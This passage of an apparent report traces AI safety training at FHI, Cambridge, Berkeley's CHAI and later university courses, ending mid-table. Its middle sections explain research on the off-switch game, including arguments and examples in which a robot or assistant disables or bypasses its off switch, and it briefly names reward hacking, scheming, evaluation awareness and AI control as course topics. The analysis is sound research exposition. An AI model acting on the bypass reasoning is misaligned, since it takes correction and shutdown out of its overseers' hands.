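The DPhil places were fairly cheap. In February 2020, Open Philanthropy gave $939,263 (about £720,000) for new ones. If fees averaged £11,000 a year, which is a guess, each student cost about £30,000 a year, and the grant could have supported eight students for three years or six for four. Students from outside Europe would have cost a good deal more. A senior research scholar's salary came to roughly £69,000 over two years, and pension and insurance contributions would have brought the cost closer to £90,000. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) could therefore fund a three-year doctorate for about the same amount as a two-year post that led to no degree, but it had much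 less say over who the student was and what the student did.

### More money than FHI could spend

Open Philanthropy paid for much of this expansion. Its grant page, *Future of Humanity Institute*, lists up to £13,428,434 over three years from July 2018, with Cotton-Barratt's training programme among the largest items. Sandberg's figure of £13.3 million matches an earlier version of the grant text from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving. He reports that it was then the largest donation in the Faculty of Philosophy's history.

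Open Philanthropy committed $12.25 million of this, about 70% of the maximum at 2018 exchange rates, and made the rest conditional on successful hiring. According to Sandberg, the faculty had too little administrative capacity to hire as fast as FHI wanted and later froze hiring, so a large but unspecified part of the grant remained unspent.

FHI still grew quickly at first. Shortly before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors, and its research meetings were standing room only. Starting in 2020, the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising.

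It is unclear how complete the freeze was. The Future of Humanity Institute advertised for around eight more research scholars to start in spring 2021, and Open Philanthropy lists a 2021 grant of $3,121,861, paid through the University, for the institute's programmes for early-career researchers. Sandberg does not give the month the freeze began or its terms. It may have started late in 2020, or the faculty may have made exceptions for people who already had outside funding.

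As a result, he writes, senior researchers left, and so did the junior researchers FHI had worked hard to recruit. The AI governance team, which had become the institute's largest, left the University in 2021 and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Late in 2023, the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

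The two training schemes carried very different risks for participants. A research scholar's job depended on FHI's money and the faculty's willingness to issue contracts. A DPhil student who started in October 2020 might still have been writing a thesis when FHI closed. That student would have lost a desk and some useful colleagues, but kept their place on the degree because it came from a department.

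### Why FHI closed

Sandberg describes the last years of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". After the funder and the University had both approved one small grant, getting the money into FHI's account took reading and writing 308 emails. An administrator jokingly made that amount of work a unit called the Oxford. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes a similar complaint in the institute's closing statement about "increasing administrative headwinds" from the faculty.

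A University spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers how best to organise its research and had decided to close FHI "after such consideration". The spokesperson also recognised the institute's contribution and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. The University told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the decision had been difficult. It did not give a specific reason or answer the complaints about bureaucracy in either statement.

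Cherwell's article also mentioned two scandals. In January 2023, Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had written in the 1990s. Shortly before, police had arrested Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of effective altruism, over a multibillion-dollar fraud. FHI had close ties to effective altruism, and both scandals probably hurt its standing. The freeze had begun at least two years earlier, so they did not start the conflict, but they may have made the faculty less willing to settle it.

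The faculty has a fairly good case even without any scandal. It had around 60 permanent academic posts, according to FHI's job description, and by 2019 it also employed FHI's roughly 40 staff, some of whom worked on biosecurity, machine learning or Chinese AI policy. FHI deliberately used contracts of two or three years because Oxford found it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and Sandberg estimates that only about 30% of staff were offered an extension. An institute of 40 run on those terms would need to replace something like ten people a year just to stay the same size. Each replacement required an advertisement, a panel, a contract and often a visa, so FHI's method of finding good researchers created much of the paperwork it complained about.

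Sandberg accepts part of the blame. He thinks FHI did too little to build a lasting relationship with the faculty, several times misjudged how other parts of the University would take its messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. These admissions are easier to believe than his complaints because he had little reason to invent them.

Some of the complaints also look overstated. He writes that the rules made it impossible to hire people without a conventional academic background, such as a research post at an elite university. But FHI's advertisements show that it could recruit researchers with only a first degree, at least to junior posts. He may have been referring to senior posts or to FHI's last few years.

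Nobody outside the University can say with much confidence how to divide the blame, but this may not matter much to someone planning a training programme. Even in the account most favourable to the faculty, FHI accepted a very large grant for hiring people without first making sure that its employer could hire them.

### Cambridge's two centres

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge started in 2012 with help from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, played a key role in setting it up and became its founding executive director. CSER studies several threats to humanity, including AI.

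Its most important contribution to AI research at Cambridge was probably the grant proposal that won £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, for a separate Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues developed the proposal, and the centre opened in 2016 under Huw Price, a professor of philosophy, with the machine learning professor Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy.

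Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*, wrote that he wanted the best people in the field to be able to expect lasting careers. The grant ran for ten years, far longer than an FHI contract, but he expected it to create about ten postdoctoral jobs (research posts for people with doctorates) at Cambridge and its partner universities. There was no promise of doctoral places in the announcement.

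The new centre's subject was also broader than long-term AI safety. It put safe and beneficial AI at the core of its plans, but it would also study autonomous weapons and other near-term problems. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had a still broader subject. Its *Four Month Report October 2019* (2020) lists six peer-reviewed papers, on subjects including the ethics of human extinction, disaster response and the decline of the Roman Empire. Only one, on when AI researchers should publish their results, was plainly about AI. A student there would have had interesting colleagues, but perhaps few who could check a machine learning experiment.

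Doctoral students could work with either centre, but only as students of a Cambridge faculty or department. The degree committee of that faculty or department decides whether to recommend an applicant for admission and later considers the examiners' reports on the thesis. Price could supervise a doctorate in philosophy and Ghahramani one in engineering because of their professorships, and they could have done so without the centre. A postdoctoral researcher on a short contract, even with a department's permission to supervise, could not promise to stay for the three or four years that the student would need.

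The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) reports that its researchers also mentored the Cambridge students who set up the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which brings together members of the British Parliament interested in long-term risks. Those students would have had to find willing politicians, arrange speakers and learn what Parliament could do. In 2025, employers complained that many technically strong candidates for policy jobs knew too little about these things.

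Both Cambridge centres outlived FHI. In 2023 the University brought them together in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. The Leverhulme Centre also started a master's degree in AI ethics. Its original ten years of funding run out in 2026, so it now depends on whatever Cambridge and other donors have agreed to pay. The centres may have survived because they handled university politics better than FHI did. The Leverhulme Centre, for example, started with an established professor in charge and the support of Cambridge's interdisciplinary humanities centre. But Cambridge may simply have been more patient than Oxford, and three centres are too few to show which explanation is right.

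### Centres and departments together

The case for a centre is strongest when no department will take the subject seriously. FHI was paying people to work on technical AI safety in 2011, when few computer science departments would probably have done so. FHI could also put a lawyer, a biologist and a mathematician in the same lunchroom, which is especially useful for policy research. Sandberg quotes a member of FHI who thought that the institute depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture, and that an administrator probably could not reproduce it by copying its organisation. Sandberg concludes that anyone who wants to try should first ask which important topics the new institute would work on.

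Technical students have less reason than before to train at a research centre. As of 2026, employers want people who have run large experiments and published in machine learning, and a computer science or engineering department is the natural place to learn to do both. A centre can still add funding, colleagues from other subjects and a reason to work on safety.

Oxford still combines the two this way. The Institute for Ethics in AI, which also belongs to the Faculty of Philosophy, offers up to two doctoral scholarships for 2026–27. According to its *DPhil Scholarships*, students apply to a department as usual, the department nominates suitable candidates from those it has offered places, and the institute interviews a shortlist and picks the winners. The scholarship pays fees and living costs for up to three years. This closely resembles FHI's 2018 scheme. The arrangement evidently suits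 Oxford, and it gives students some protection if the centre runs into trouble.

A centre could help doctoral students in AI safety get a supervisor by paying for part of a permanent post in a computer science department, on the condition that whoever held it would take such students. The department would have to agree to the appointment, and the centre would lose some control over it. In exchange, the students would have someone who could vote on admissions, supervise a whole doctorate and stay if the centre closed. Stuart Russell, a partner of the Leverhulme Centre, was already in roughly this position as a professor of computer science at Berkeley with his own doctoral students.

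## Doctoral students in a computer science department at Berkeley

In August 2016, Stuart Russell, a computer science professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. He wanted the centre to train people as well as do research. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) quotes his hope of finding "some excellent PhD students and postdocs" and training them to take the work forward. CHAI does not award its own degree. Its students take an ordinary Berkeley doctorate, usually in computer science, and must meet the same departmental requirements as other students.

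### Professors first

Most of the launch money came from Open Philanthropy (2016), which gave $5,555,550 over five years. It hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make AI safety easier to learn about and give it a secure place within machine learning. The grant averaged about $1.1 million a year, while Russell expected to spend up to $2 million in the first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy saw only a 50% chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation among the funder's technical advisers.

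Seven other professors joined Russell at the start. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan worked on robotics and machine learning at Berkeley, and Tom Griffiths worked on psychology there. The other four were computer scientists, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. Russell recruited colleagues who already had professorships and students, so he avoided the trouble that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had in appointing senior people from other disciplines.

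A student normally joins CHAI by becoming a doctoral student of one of its professors. According to computer scientist Emma Pierson's entry in CHAI's *Our People*, applicants should apply to Berkeley and name her in the application. The department therefore makes the decision, although a professor who wants a particular student presumably has some influence.

Some students joined by other routes. Rohin Shah started his doctorate in 2014, working on software that writes programs, and moved to CHAI in his fourth year after deciding that AI safety was important. Others came first as interns, which gives a supervisor weeks of evidence about an applicant. Beth Barnes, one of the Cambridge students behind the parliamentary group on future generations, was in the first group of interns in 2017. Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein and Michelle Li interned and later returned as doctoral students.

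### The off-switch game

Russell sums up the worry that a capable machine would resist being turned off as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This worry is hard to write a thesis about because it does not specify the machine, what it knows or what would count as a solution.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell had been a doctoral student at Berkeley since 2013, advised by Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. Three months after CHAI opened, the four of them modeled the worry that a robot might disable its off switch as a single decision in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The robot in the paper wants whatever its human wants but is unsure what that is. It is considering one action. It can take that action, which includes disabling its off switch; it can switch itself off; or it can propose the action and let the human decide.

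Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows which it is.

| Robot's choice | Result if the action is good | Result if the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is the best choice because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. The average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

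This result depends on the robot's uncertainty. In many standard planning problems, a robot that is unsure how much an outcome is worth can use the average and ignore the uncertainty. Here the average is 2, so a robot that did this would act. But using the average works only if the robot can't learn more about what the human wants, and here it can learn from whether the human reaches for the switch.

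Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version. The advantage of deferring over the next best choice is the smaller of the average loss the human prevents by stopping bad actions (0.4 × 10 = 4) and the average gain from allowing good ones (0.6 × 10 = 6). Here the advantage is 4, the difference between 6 for deferring and 2 for acting directly. It stays above zero as long as the robot gives some probability both to the action being good and to it being bad, and disappears if the robot becomes certain.

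The proof assumes that the robot is trying to serve the human and that its probabilities are sound. It also assumes that the human knows what the action is worth to her and decides accordingly. Finally, it assumes that asking her has no downside, that she and the robot interact only once, and that her decision is the robot's only source of further information.

Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The average from deferring falls to 6 − 10e, which is still better than acting if she errs less than 40% of the time. In this two-outcome example, a robot that would otherwise act should defer whenever the human's error rate is lower than the robot's own probability that the action is bad. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good should ignore a human who errs 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell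 and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

They also analyse a subtler kind of error, in which the human often slips when little is at stake but rarely when a lot is. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

σ² × R − |μ| × C

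where R is how sharply the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, on average, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty in the robot and good judgement in the human both favour deferring. A designer still can't make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too unsure to propose anything useful. In the simulations, the cost of extra uncertainty grew as the robot had more actions to choose from.

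A doctoral student could finish a project like this. It has definitions, a theorem that others can check, and a result that could have turned out differently. Almost every assumption in it could also be the subject of another paper. By May 2017, Smitha Milli, who started a doctorate at Berkeley that year, had written *Should Robots be Obedient?* with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell. Elsewhere, Wängberg and colleagues replaced the model of human error with a more general one in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017).

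Seven years later, newcomers to CHAI were still finding projects in the off-switch game. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In its example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code works with. All four combinations are equally likely.

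| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on 1.0 and agree on 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So an assistant should sometimes bypass the off switch, even when it wants exactly what the person wants and the person is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the person more information makes the assistant defer less. Andrew Garber was a CHAI intern who had just finished a bachelor's degree in statistics.

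### When the designers get it wrong

Carey (2017) raises the most damaging objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, which is that a programmer might make a mistake in the robot's model of human values. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider theory behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a person wants by working with them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) funded Carey's research.

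In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus where a minus should be, so that the robot calculates the risky action to be worth 2 or 54. A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human says, because both numbers are bigger than 1. It loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5, and the other 95% can't make up for this because no outcome is worth more than 2.

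Adding an off switch changes nothing if the robot can choose whether to obey it. The faulty robot listens to the human, correctly works out her situation and still draws the wrong conclusion. If the designers hard-wire the switch, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will bypass the switch if it finds a way to.

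MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related objection, "fully updated deference", which Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains. The robot may have other ways to find out what people want. In the first example, suppose it could disable the switch, study the human until it knew whether the action was good, and act only if it was. This also yields 6, so deferring has no advantage, and if the human ever makes mistakes, disabling the switch is better. If the robot's method of learning is flawed, it will confidently pursue the wrong thing, and nobody will be able to stop it.

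Russell replied that the objection assumes a robot that is completely confident in something false, which should happen only if its designers gave the truth a probability of zero at the start. He added that a robot whose idea of human values was 0.1% off would probably still serve people far better than they could serve themselves. Yudkowsky answered that the robot doesn't have to be certain to stop deferring. It will stop once it expects that further evidence won't be worth collecting. He also thought that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would settle on something far from human values. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the two mainly disagreed about whether a robot could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing would correct.

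The critics seem to have the stronger argument. People want an off switch in case the designers have made a mistake, but the theorem holds only if the designers got the most important part right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged both gaps in their conclusion, where they listed errors in the model as future work and warned that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch.

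In practice, nobody knew how to build this kind of uncertainty about human wishes into a system trained by deep learning. Russell accepted this but thought future AI might combine deep learning with methods that people can program more directly. Four years later, the leading models still depend on deep learning, so the off-switch game remains more useful for thinking about shutdown than for building a machine that accepts it.

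The game was still a good training exercise because it made the worry about shutdown precise enough for Carey to find the assumption that failed and for Garber to change a different one. A student who worked through the original paper and both replies would learn a lot about how to state a safety claim and find where it fails.

### Thirty-two papers and four doctorates

*CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) lists 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated academics and about 30 other graduate and postdoctoral researchers at CHAI, roughly 25 of them doctoral students. From May 2022 to April 2023, student researchers published 32 papers and four students completed doctorates (Russell, 2023, *Progress Report*).

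The table lists those four along with earlier and later graduates. For graduates who finished in 2022 or after April 2023, it shows the job listed on CHAI's staff page in September 2026, which may not be their first.

| Graduate | Doctorate | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | Assistant professor, MIT |
| Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | Research scientist, DeepMind |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015–2021 | Postdoc, Cornell Tech |
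| Vael Gates | 2016–2021 | Postdoc, Stanford |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2016–2021 | Research scientist, Cruise (self-driving cars) |
| Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | Research scientist, Meta |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2018–2022 | Director, Center for AI Safety |
| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit he founded |
| Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | DeepMind |
| Paria Rashidinejad | Finished 2022–23 | Postdoc, Berkeley AI Research |
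| Andrea Bajcsy | Finished 2022–23 | Professor, Carnegie Mellon |
| Sam Toyer | 2018–2024 | Model safety team, OpenAI |
| Olivia Watkins | 2019–2024 | Technical staff, OpenAI |
| Scott Emmons | Finished by 2026 | Research scientist, Google DeepMind |

Russell counts six doctorates between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, but the sixth person, Karthika Mohan, was a postdoc who left for a job at Oregon State University. The table therefore lists five for that period.

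At least five of the 14 clearly went into technical AI safety: Shah, Hendrycks, Gleave, Toyer and Emmons. The count is six if it includes Hadfield-Menell, a professor who works on alignment. Others went into robotics, machine learning theory or the effects of social media. It is unclear how much of this CHAI caused, since several of them had started their doctorates before it opened.

This route is slow. Nobody in the table who started in 2016 or later finished before 2021, and Dennis and Gleave finished in 2023. A donor who funded a centre in 2016 because employers were short of people would have waited at least five years for its first new students to graduate. CHAI got early results from people like Hadfield-Menell and Shah, who were already at Berkeley and could change research direction. Unlike a new institute, a department with many doctoral students in machine learning has such people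 from the start.

CHAI's staff page listed 20 doctoral students and one master's student in September 2026. The real number is probably lower, since seven of the 20 started in 2019 or 2020 and several may have graduated. The page is out of date in places, and one entry still describes a student who arrived in 2022 as a first-year. The newest student listed started in autumn 2025. Funding may also be a concern, because Open Philanthropy's current grant ends in about 2026. The grant, a 2021 renewal, provided $11,955,246 over five years, partly to expand student training.

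### Good company and other people's standards

A CHAI student leaves with a degree that employers recognise. Most of the people in the table have the kind of doctorate that Oxford asked for when it advertised for a senior researcher in 2026. If interest in long-term AI safety had faded, they could still have found work.

Doctoral students probably gain as much from the company of others working on AI safety as from the degree itself. Daniel Filan, another of Russell's students, interviewed Hadfield-Menell for his podcast when Hadfield-Menell was about to graduate. Filan (2021) recalls that their many long conversations during Filan's first couple of years at Berkeley helped shape how he saw research on AI risk. A doctoral student working alone under a tolerant supervisor would not have such conversations. CHAI also gave newcomers a reading list, published at the end of 2016, and an annual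 workshop from 2017.

In return, students have to do work that other computer scientists value. CHAI made this a policy, and Russell reports that it aimed most of its papers at the most selective mainstream conferences so that its approach would become normal instead of staying within "a relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". Sometimes students can do this without compromising their safety research. For example, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues found a simple strategy that beats Go programs stronger than any human player, although Russell notes that no human would fall for it. The work shows that very capable systems can fail in ways their designers never noticed, and a leading machine learning conference accepted it.

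Other work on the same publication list is further from long-term safety. Rashidinejad's papers with Russell are about how a system can learn from a fixed set of past data without being overconfident. This is respectable machine learning that might one day help with safety, but a student could write a whole thesis on it without considering the loss of human control. Pierson, whose entry invites doctoral applicants, works on inequality and healthcare. A place with a CHAI professor therefore doesn't guarantee training in long-term AI safety.

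It is hard to know how often the department or the conferences pushed students away from safety. Nobody has published a list of the projects that CHAI students dropped because reviewers wouldn't like them, and some students probably preferred the other work. The pressure should be weakest for people whose ideas lead to theorems or experiments. It would be much stronger for a student who wanted to spend three years working out which risks matter most, and who would have been better suited to FHI's Research Scholars Programme. A student interested in policy would also find fewer suitable supervisors in a computer science department.

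CHAI also depends heavily on Russell. At least 11 of the 20 doctoral students on its page name him as an advisor. He earned his first degree in 1982, and if he retired, the department would let existing students finish but would have no obligation to replace him with somebody who cares about AI safety.

Some of CHAI's graduates can now help supervise students. Besides Hadfield-Menell and Bajcsy, its former doctoral students include Dorsa Sadigh, a professor at Stanford, and Jaime Fernández Fisac, a professor at Princeton. Hadfield-Menell advised Julian Yocum during Yocum's degrees at MIT, and Yocum started a doctorate at CHAI in autumn 2024.

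## Writing a syllabus

A doctoral student at Berkeley could learn about AI safety from colleagues nearby. People elsewhere needed guidance on what to read, and researchers wrote several reading lists for them from 2015 onwards. The early lists differ on what a beginner should learn first, and little of the safety research they include is on the reading lists of 2025.

### The first reading lists

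In February 2015, Nate Soares of MIRI published an annotated bibliography to accompany the institute's research plans. It covered six topics: realistic world models, idealised decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection (how an agent can reason about a successor smarter than itself), corrigibility and value learning. Soares listed the readings for each topic in a good order for learning. A mathematician could have started on them at once, but they were poor preparation for joining a machine learning group.

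*AI safety syllabus* (Leike, 2016) consisted mostly of technical background. Jan Leike, who had just written a doctoral thesis on AI theory at the Australian National University, wrote it for undergraduates in mathematics and computer science and for people moving in from other subjects. 80,000 Hours published it in August 2016. It recommended 19 textbooks, usually with chapter numbers, though some were alternatives to one another. They covered machine learning, statistics, deep learning, classical AI, game theory and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Logic, complexity theory and formal verification were optional. The only research on safety was four papers listing open problems, which Leike mentioned near the end in his advice on doctorates.

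He thought students should do a doctorate in machine learning or a related subject, master that subject first, and turn to safety once they felt comfortable, for example in the final one or two years. He also thought undergraduates should choose a thesis based on its supervisor and work on whatever the supervisor found interesting, because students who pursued their own ideas usually got less supervision.

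Leike's advice was sensible in 2016, when very few professors could supervise a thesis on long-term AI safety. Rohin Shah did something similar at Berkeley, moving into safety in his fourth year. But a student who started a four-year doctorate that autumn and followed Leike's advice would have reached safety research in 2018 or 2019, with much of the thesis already written on something else. Students in 2026 don't have to wait, because they can take a course on safety in their first year and publish safety research at the main machine learning conferences. Leike's emphasis on machine learning has held up better, since employers such as Oxford still ask for it.

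80,000 Hours later told readers to use a longer list instead, the *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials*, which CHAI at Berkeley published around December 2016. MIRI's *December 2016 Newsletter* (2016) credits several AI safety researchers with helping to compile it. Clark recommended the bibliography's 200 resources to readers of his AI newsletter.

The bibliography sorted its readings into 14 categories and gave each reading a priority from 1 to 5, so that users could hide the less important ones. It explained several categories with the example of a household robot. If the robot resists being switched off, that is a problem of corrigibility. It may reprogram its own camera to show a spotless house, which is a problem of reward engineering. It might also lock everyone out of the living room to keep it tidy, because nobody told it the unspoken rules of a household. Preference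 inference covers ways for a machine to learn such rules. The examples were excellent, but the bibliography had no exercises. It best suited readers with a supervisor who could tell them which ten of the 200 readings to choose.

Both Leike and CHAI recommended a paper that a machine learning student could start work from directly. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five practical problems behind accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended:

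- avoiding damaging side effects
- preventing reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing the job
- supervising a system when checking its work is expensive (scalable oversight)
- letting a system explore safely while it learns
- coping with situations unlike those in training

### University courses in 2018

By spring 2018, at least two American universities were teaching courses with "AI safety" in the title. Dorsa Sadigh ran Stanford's *CS 521* (2018) as a weekly seminar with outside speakers, and students earned credit by attending six of the eight talks in April and May. Three talks were about self-driving cars, and others covered images that fool neural networks, data privacy and safe learning in robots.

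Only two talks were clearly about long-term AI safety. Paul Christiano, by then at OpenAI, explained how to train a system for tasks with no simple measure of success. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a justice of the California Supreme Court, discussed why governments would find it hard to regulate artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks. A seminar like this costs little and introduces students to people in the field, but attendance records aren't evidence that students learned anything.

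Chad DeChant asked for much more work in Columbia's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy* (2018). Students needed to have already taken an advanced AI course. They read three books, wrote a paper of five or six pages, sat a take-home exam and finished with either a longer research paper or a programming project. The first book was Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which took up four classes. DeChant paired it with writing by sceptics such as Ed Felten, whose series of posts argued that the "singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, is not really a singularity.

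Safety research took up only a small part of the course, which would have prepared students well to discuss AI policy but not to run experiments. Of Columbia's 27 classes before the final presentations, one covered the *Concrete Problems* paper and CHAI's work on learning human preferences, one covered formal verification, and one covered ways to explain a model's decisions. The rest covered subjects like unemployment, predictive policing, autonomous weapons and whether robots could have rights, with the economist Joseph Stiglitz as a guest speaker on inequality.

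Berkeley's course that autumn, "Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence", was closer to long-term AI safety, judging by its title. Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch started it at the end of August with help from other CHAI researchers, according to the EA Newsletter (2018).

Teachers who wanted to cover the whole field could use a new survey from Canberra. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, compared nine research agendas and found seven clusters of problems that kept recurring:

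| Cluster | Question |
|---|---|
| Value specification | How can designers get an AGI to work towards the right goals? |
| Reliability | Will it keep pursuing those goals? |
| Corrigibility | Will it cooperate when people try to fix a mistake in it? |
| Security | Can it withstand attackers? |
| Safe learning | Can it avoid fatal mistakes while it learns? |
| Intelligibility | Can people understand its decisions? |
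| Societal consequences | What will it do to law, the economy, politics and war? |

The comparison was useful because different groups used different names for closely related problems. One MIRI agenda used "error-tolerance", for example, while other researchers wrote about "corrigibility" and DeepMind about "safe interruptibility". A newcomer who met the three terms separately could easily have mistaken them for three subjects. Everitt and colleagues also found the coverage uneven, since only the Future of Life Institute's agenda was broad enough to include the consequences for society.

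### Discussion groups and online lectures

Students at universities without a course could organise one themselves if somebody else had written the syllabus. RAISE, an early attempt to write one online, was looking for volunteers in September 2017 (MIRI, 2017). *AGI Safety Fundamentals* reached many more people. *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, another group's adaptation of it, credits the original syllabus to Cambridge Effective Altruism. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo compiled and maintained that syllabus.

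The 2022 version of Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* ran for eight weeks plus a project. It put participants into groups of four to six with similar knowledge. Each week they spent about two hours on the readings and one exercise, then met with a facilitator for an hour and a half. The first half covered reasons to worry about AGI, and the second covered technical proposals. The course required no knowledge of machine learning and did not teach programming.

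The exercises required more thought than the format might suggest. In the second week, participants read about two kinds of failure. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues had collected cases where a system exploited a badly written reward. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had shown that an agent can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. In one exercise, participants had to explain why Krakovna's cases were not examples of goal misgeneralisation, then invent a new experiment that might demonstrate it. A group can do this exercise without a computer, but would have to run the experiment to find out whether it works.

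Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety recorded the lectures for another eight-week course, *Intro to ML Safety*. Its students already knew some machine learning or took an optional review of deep learning. They did written work every week and chose two of four programming assignments, such as attacking an image classifier or detecting inputs unlike the training data. Hendrycks also took ideas from engineers in older industries. One was the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an organisation uses several imperfect safeguards so that an accident happens only when the holes in all of them line up. He taught methods first and kept the main discussion of human extinction for the last week, roughly the reverse of Ngo's order.

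### Oxford, Harvard and MIT

Oxford's course *AI Safety and Alignment* ran from 13 to 17 October 2025. Fazl Barez lectured for three hours each morning from Monday to Thursday, and any Oxford student could attend. The afternoon labs were only for students of one doctoral training centre, a British programme that funds a group of doctoral students each year to work on one theme and teaches them together.

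Monday's lab covered badly specified rewards and goal misgeneralisation in simple grid worlds. Tuesday's covered two ways of training a language model to behave. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements of the model's answers, and constitutional AI uses a written set of principles. Wednesday's lab introduced activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of a model's internal activity from one run into another and checks whether the answer changes. Thursday's was a policy exercise. The students had until the following Monday to finish a 1,500-word report on one way alignment can fail. In five days, students can try four methods but can hardly complete a piece of research with any of them.

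Boaz Barak, a computer science professor who also works at OpenAI, taught Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) as a full-term course that autumn, and the university has published an unusual amount about it. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, head teaching assistant Roy Rinberg reports that 274 people filled in an interest form. Applicants also had to submit "Homework Zero" from Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), which required reproducing a result on emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. About 65 students took the course.

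The topics ranged from how companies train language models to scheming, interpretability, military uses and whether AI could speed up its own development. In most weeks, a group of students presented an experiment connected to the lecture. One planned experiment was to tell a model "You are X" for each of 10,000 notable people and use reinforcement learning to find the names that most improved its test scores. For the midterm, students reproduced one of five papers and changed something, such as the model or the prompts. For the final project, they made a poster and wrote a paper of five to ten pages. One group in Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) studied how a model can pick up another model's hidden trait, such as a fondness for owls, by training on lists of numbers the other model wrote.

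In the official evaluation, 35 students gave the course an average rating of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department (Harvard, 2025). The students had competed for places, so a compulsory course would probably score lower. They liked the guest speakers and preferred projects to problem sets, but some wanted more technical depth and more time to challenge the speakers. Rinberg mainly regretted starting projects in early November, because papers were due on 3 December. He also warns that the course took a great deal of his time.

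The student group MIT AI Alignment asks for much less. Its *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) was an eight-week summer reading group with small weekly meetings and no work in between. Members discussed topics that were hardly taught four years earlier, such as evaluation awareness (a model detecting that it is being tested) and AI control (ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm). They also covered American export controls and liability law. Anyone with a free evening could join, which is an advantage, but two hours of discussion a week is not enough to train a researcher.

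### Topics that came and went

The table compares the outlines of the lists and courses. A tick means that a topic appears in at least one outline for that year, even if it doesn't have a whole week to itself. A single reading on the topic doesn't count.

| Topic | 2015: MIRI | 2016: CHAI | 2018: Stanford, Columbia | 2022: Ngo | 2025: Oxford, Harvard | 2026: MAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory and other theory of ideal agents | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
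| Corrigibility | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
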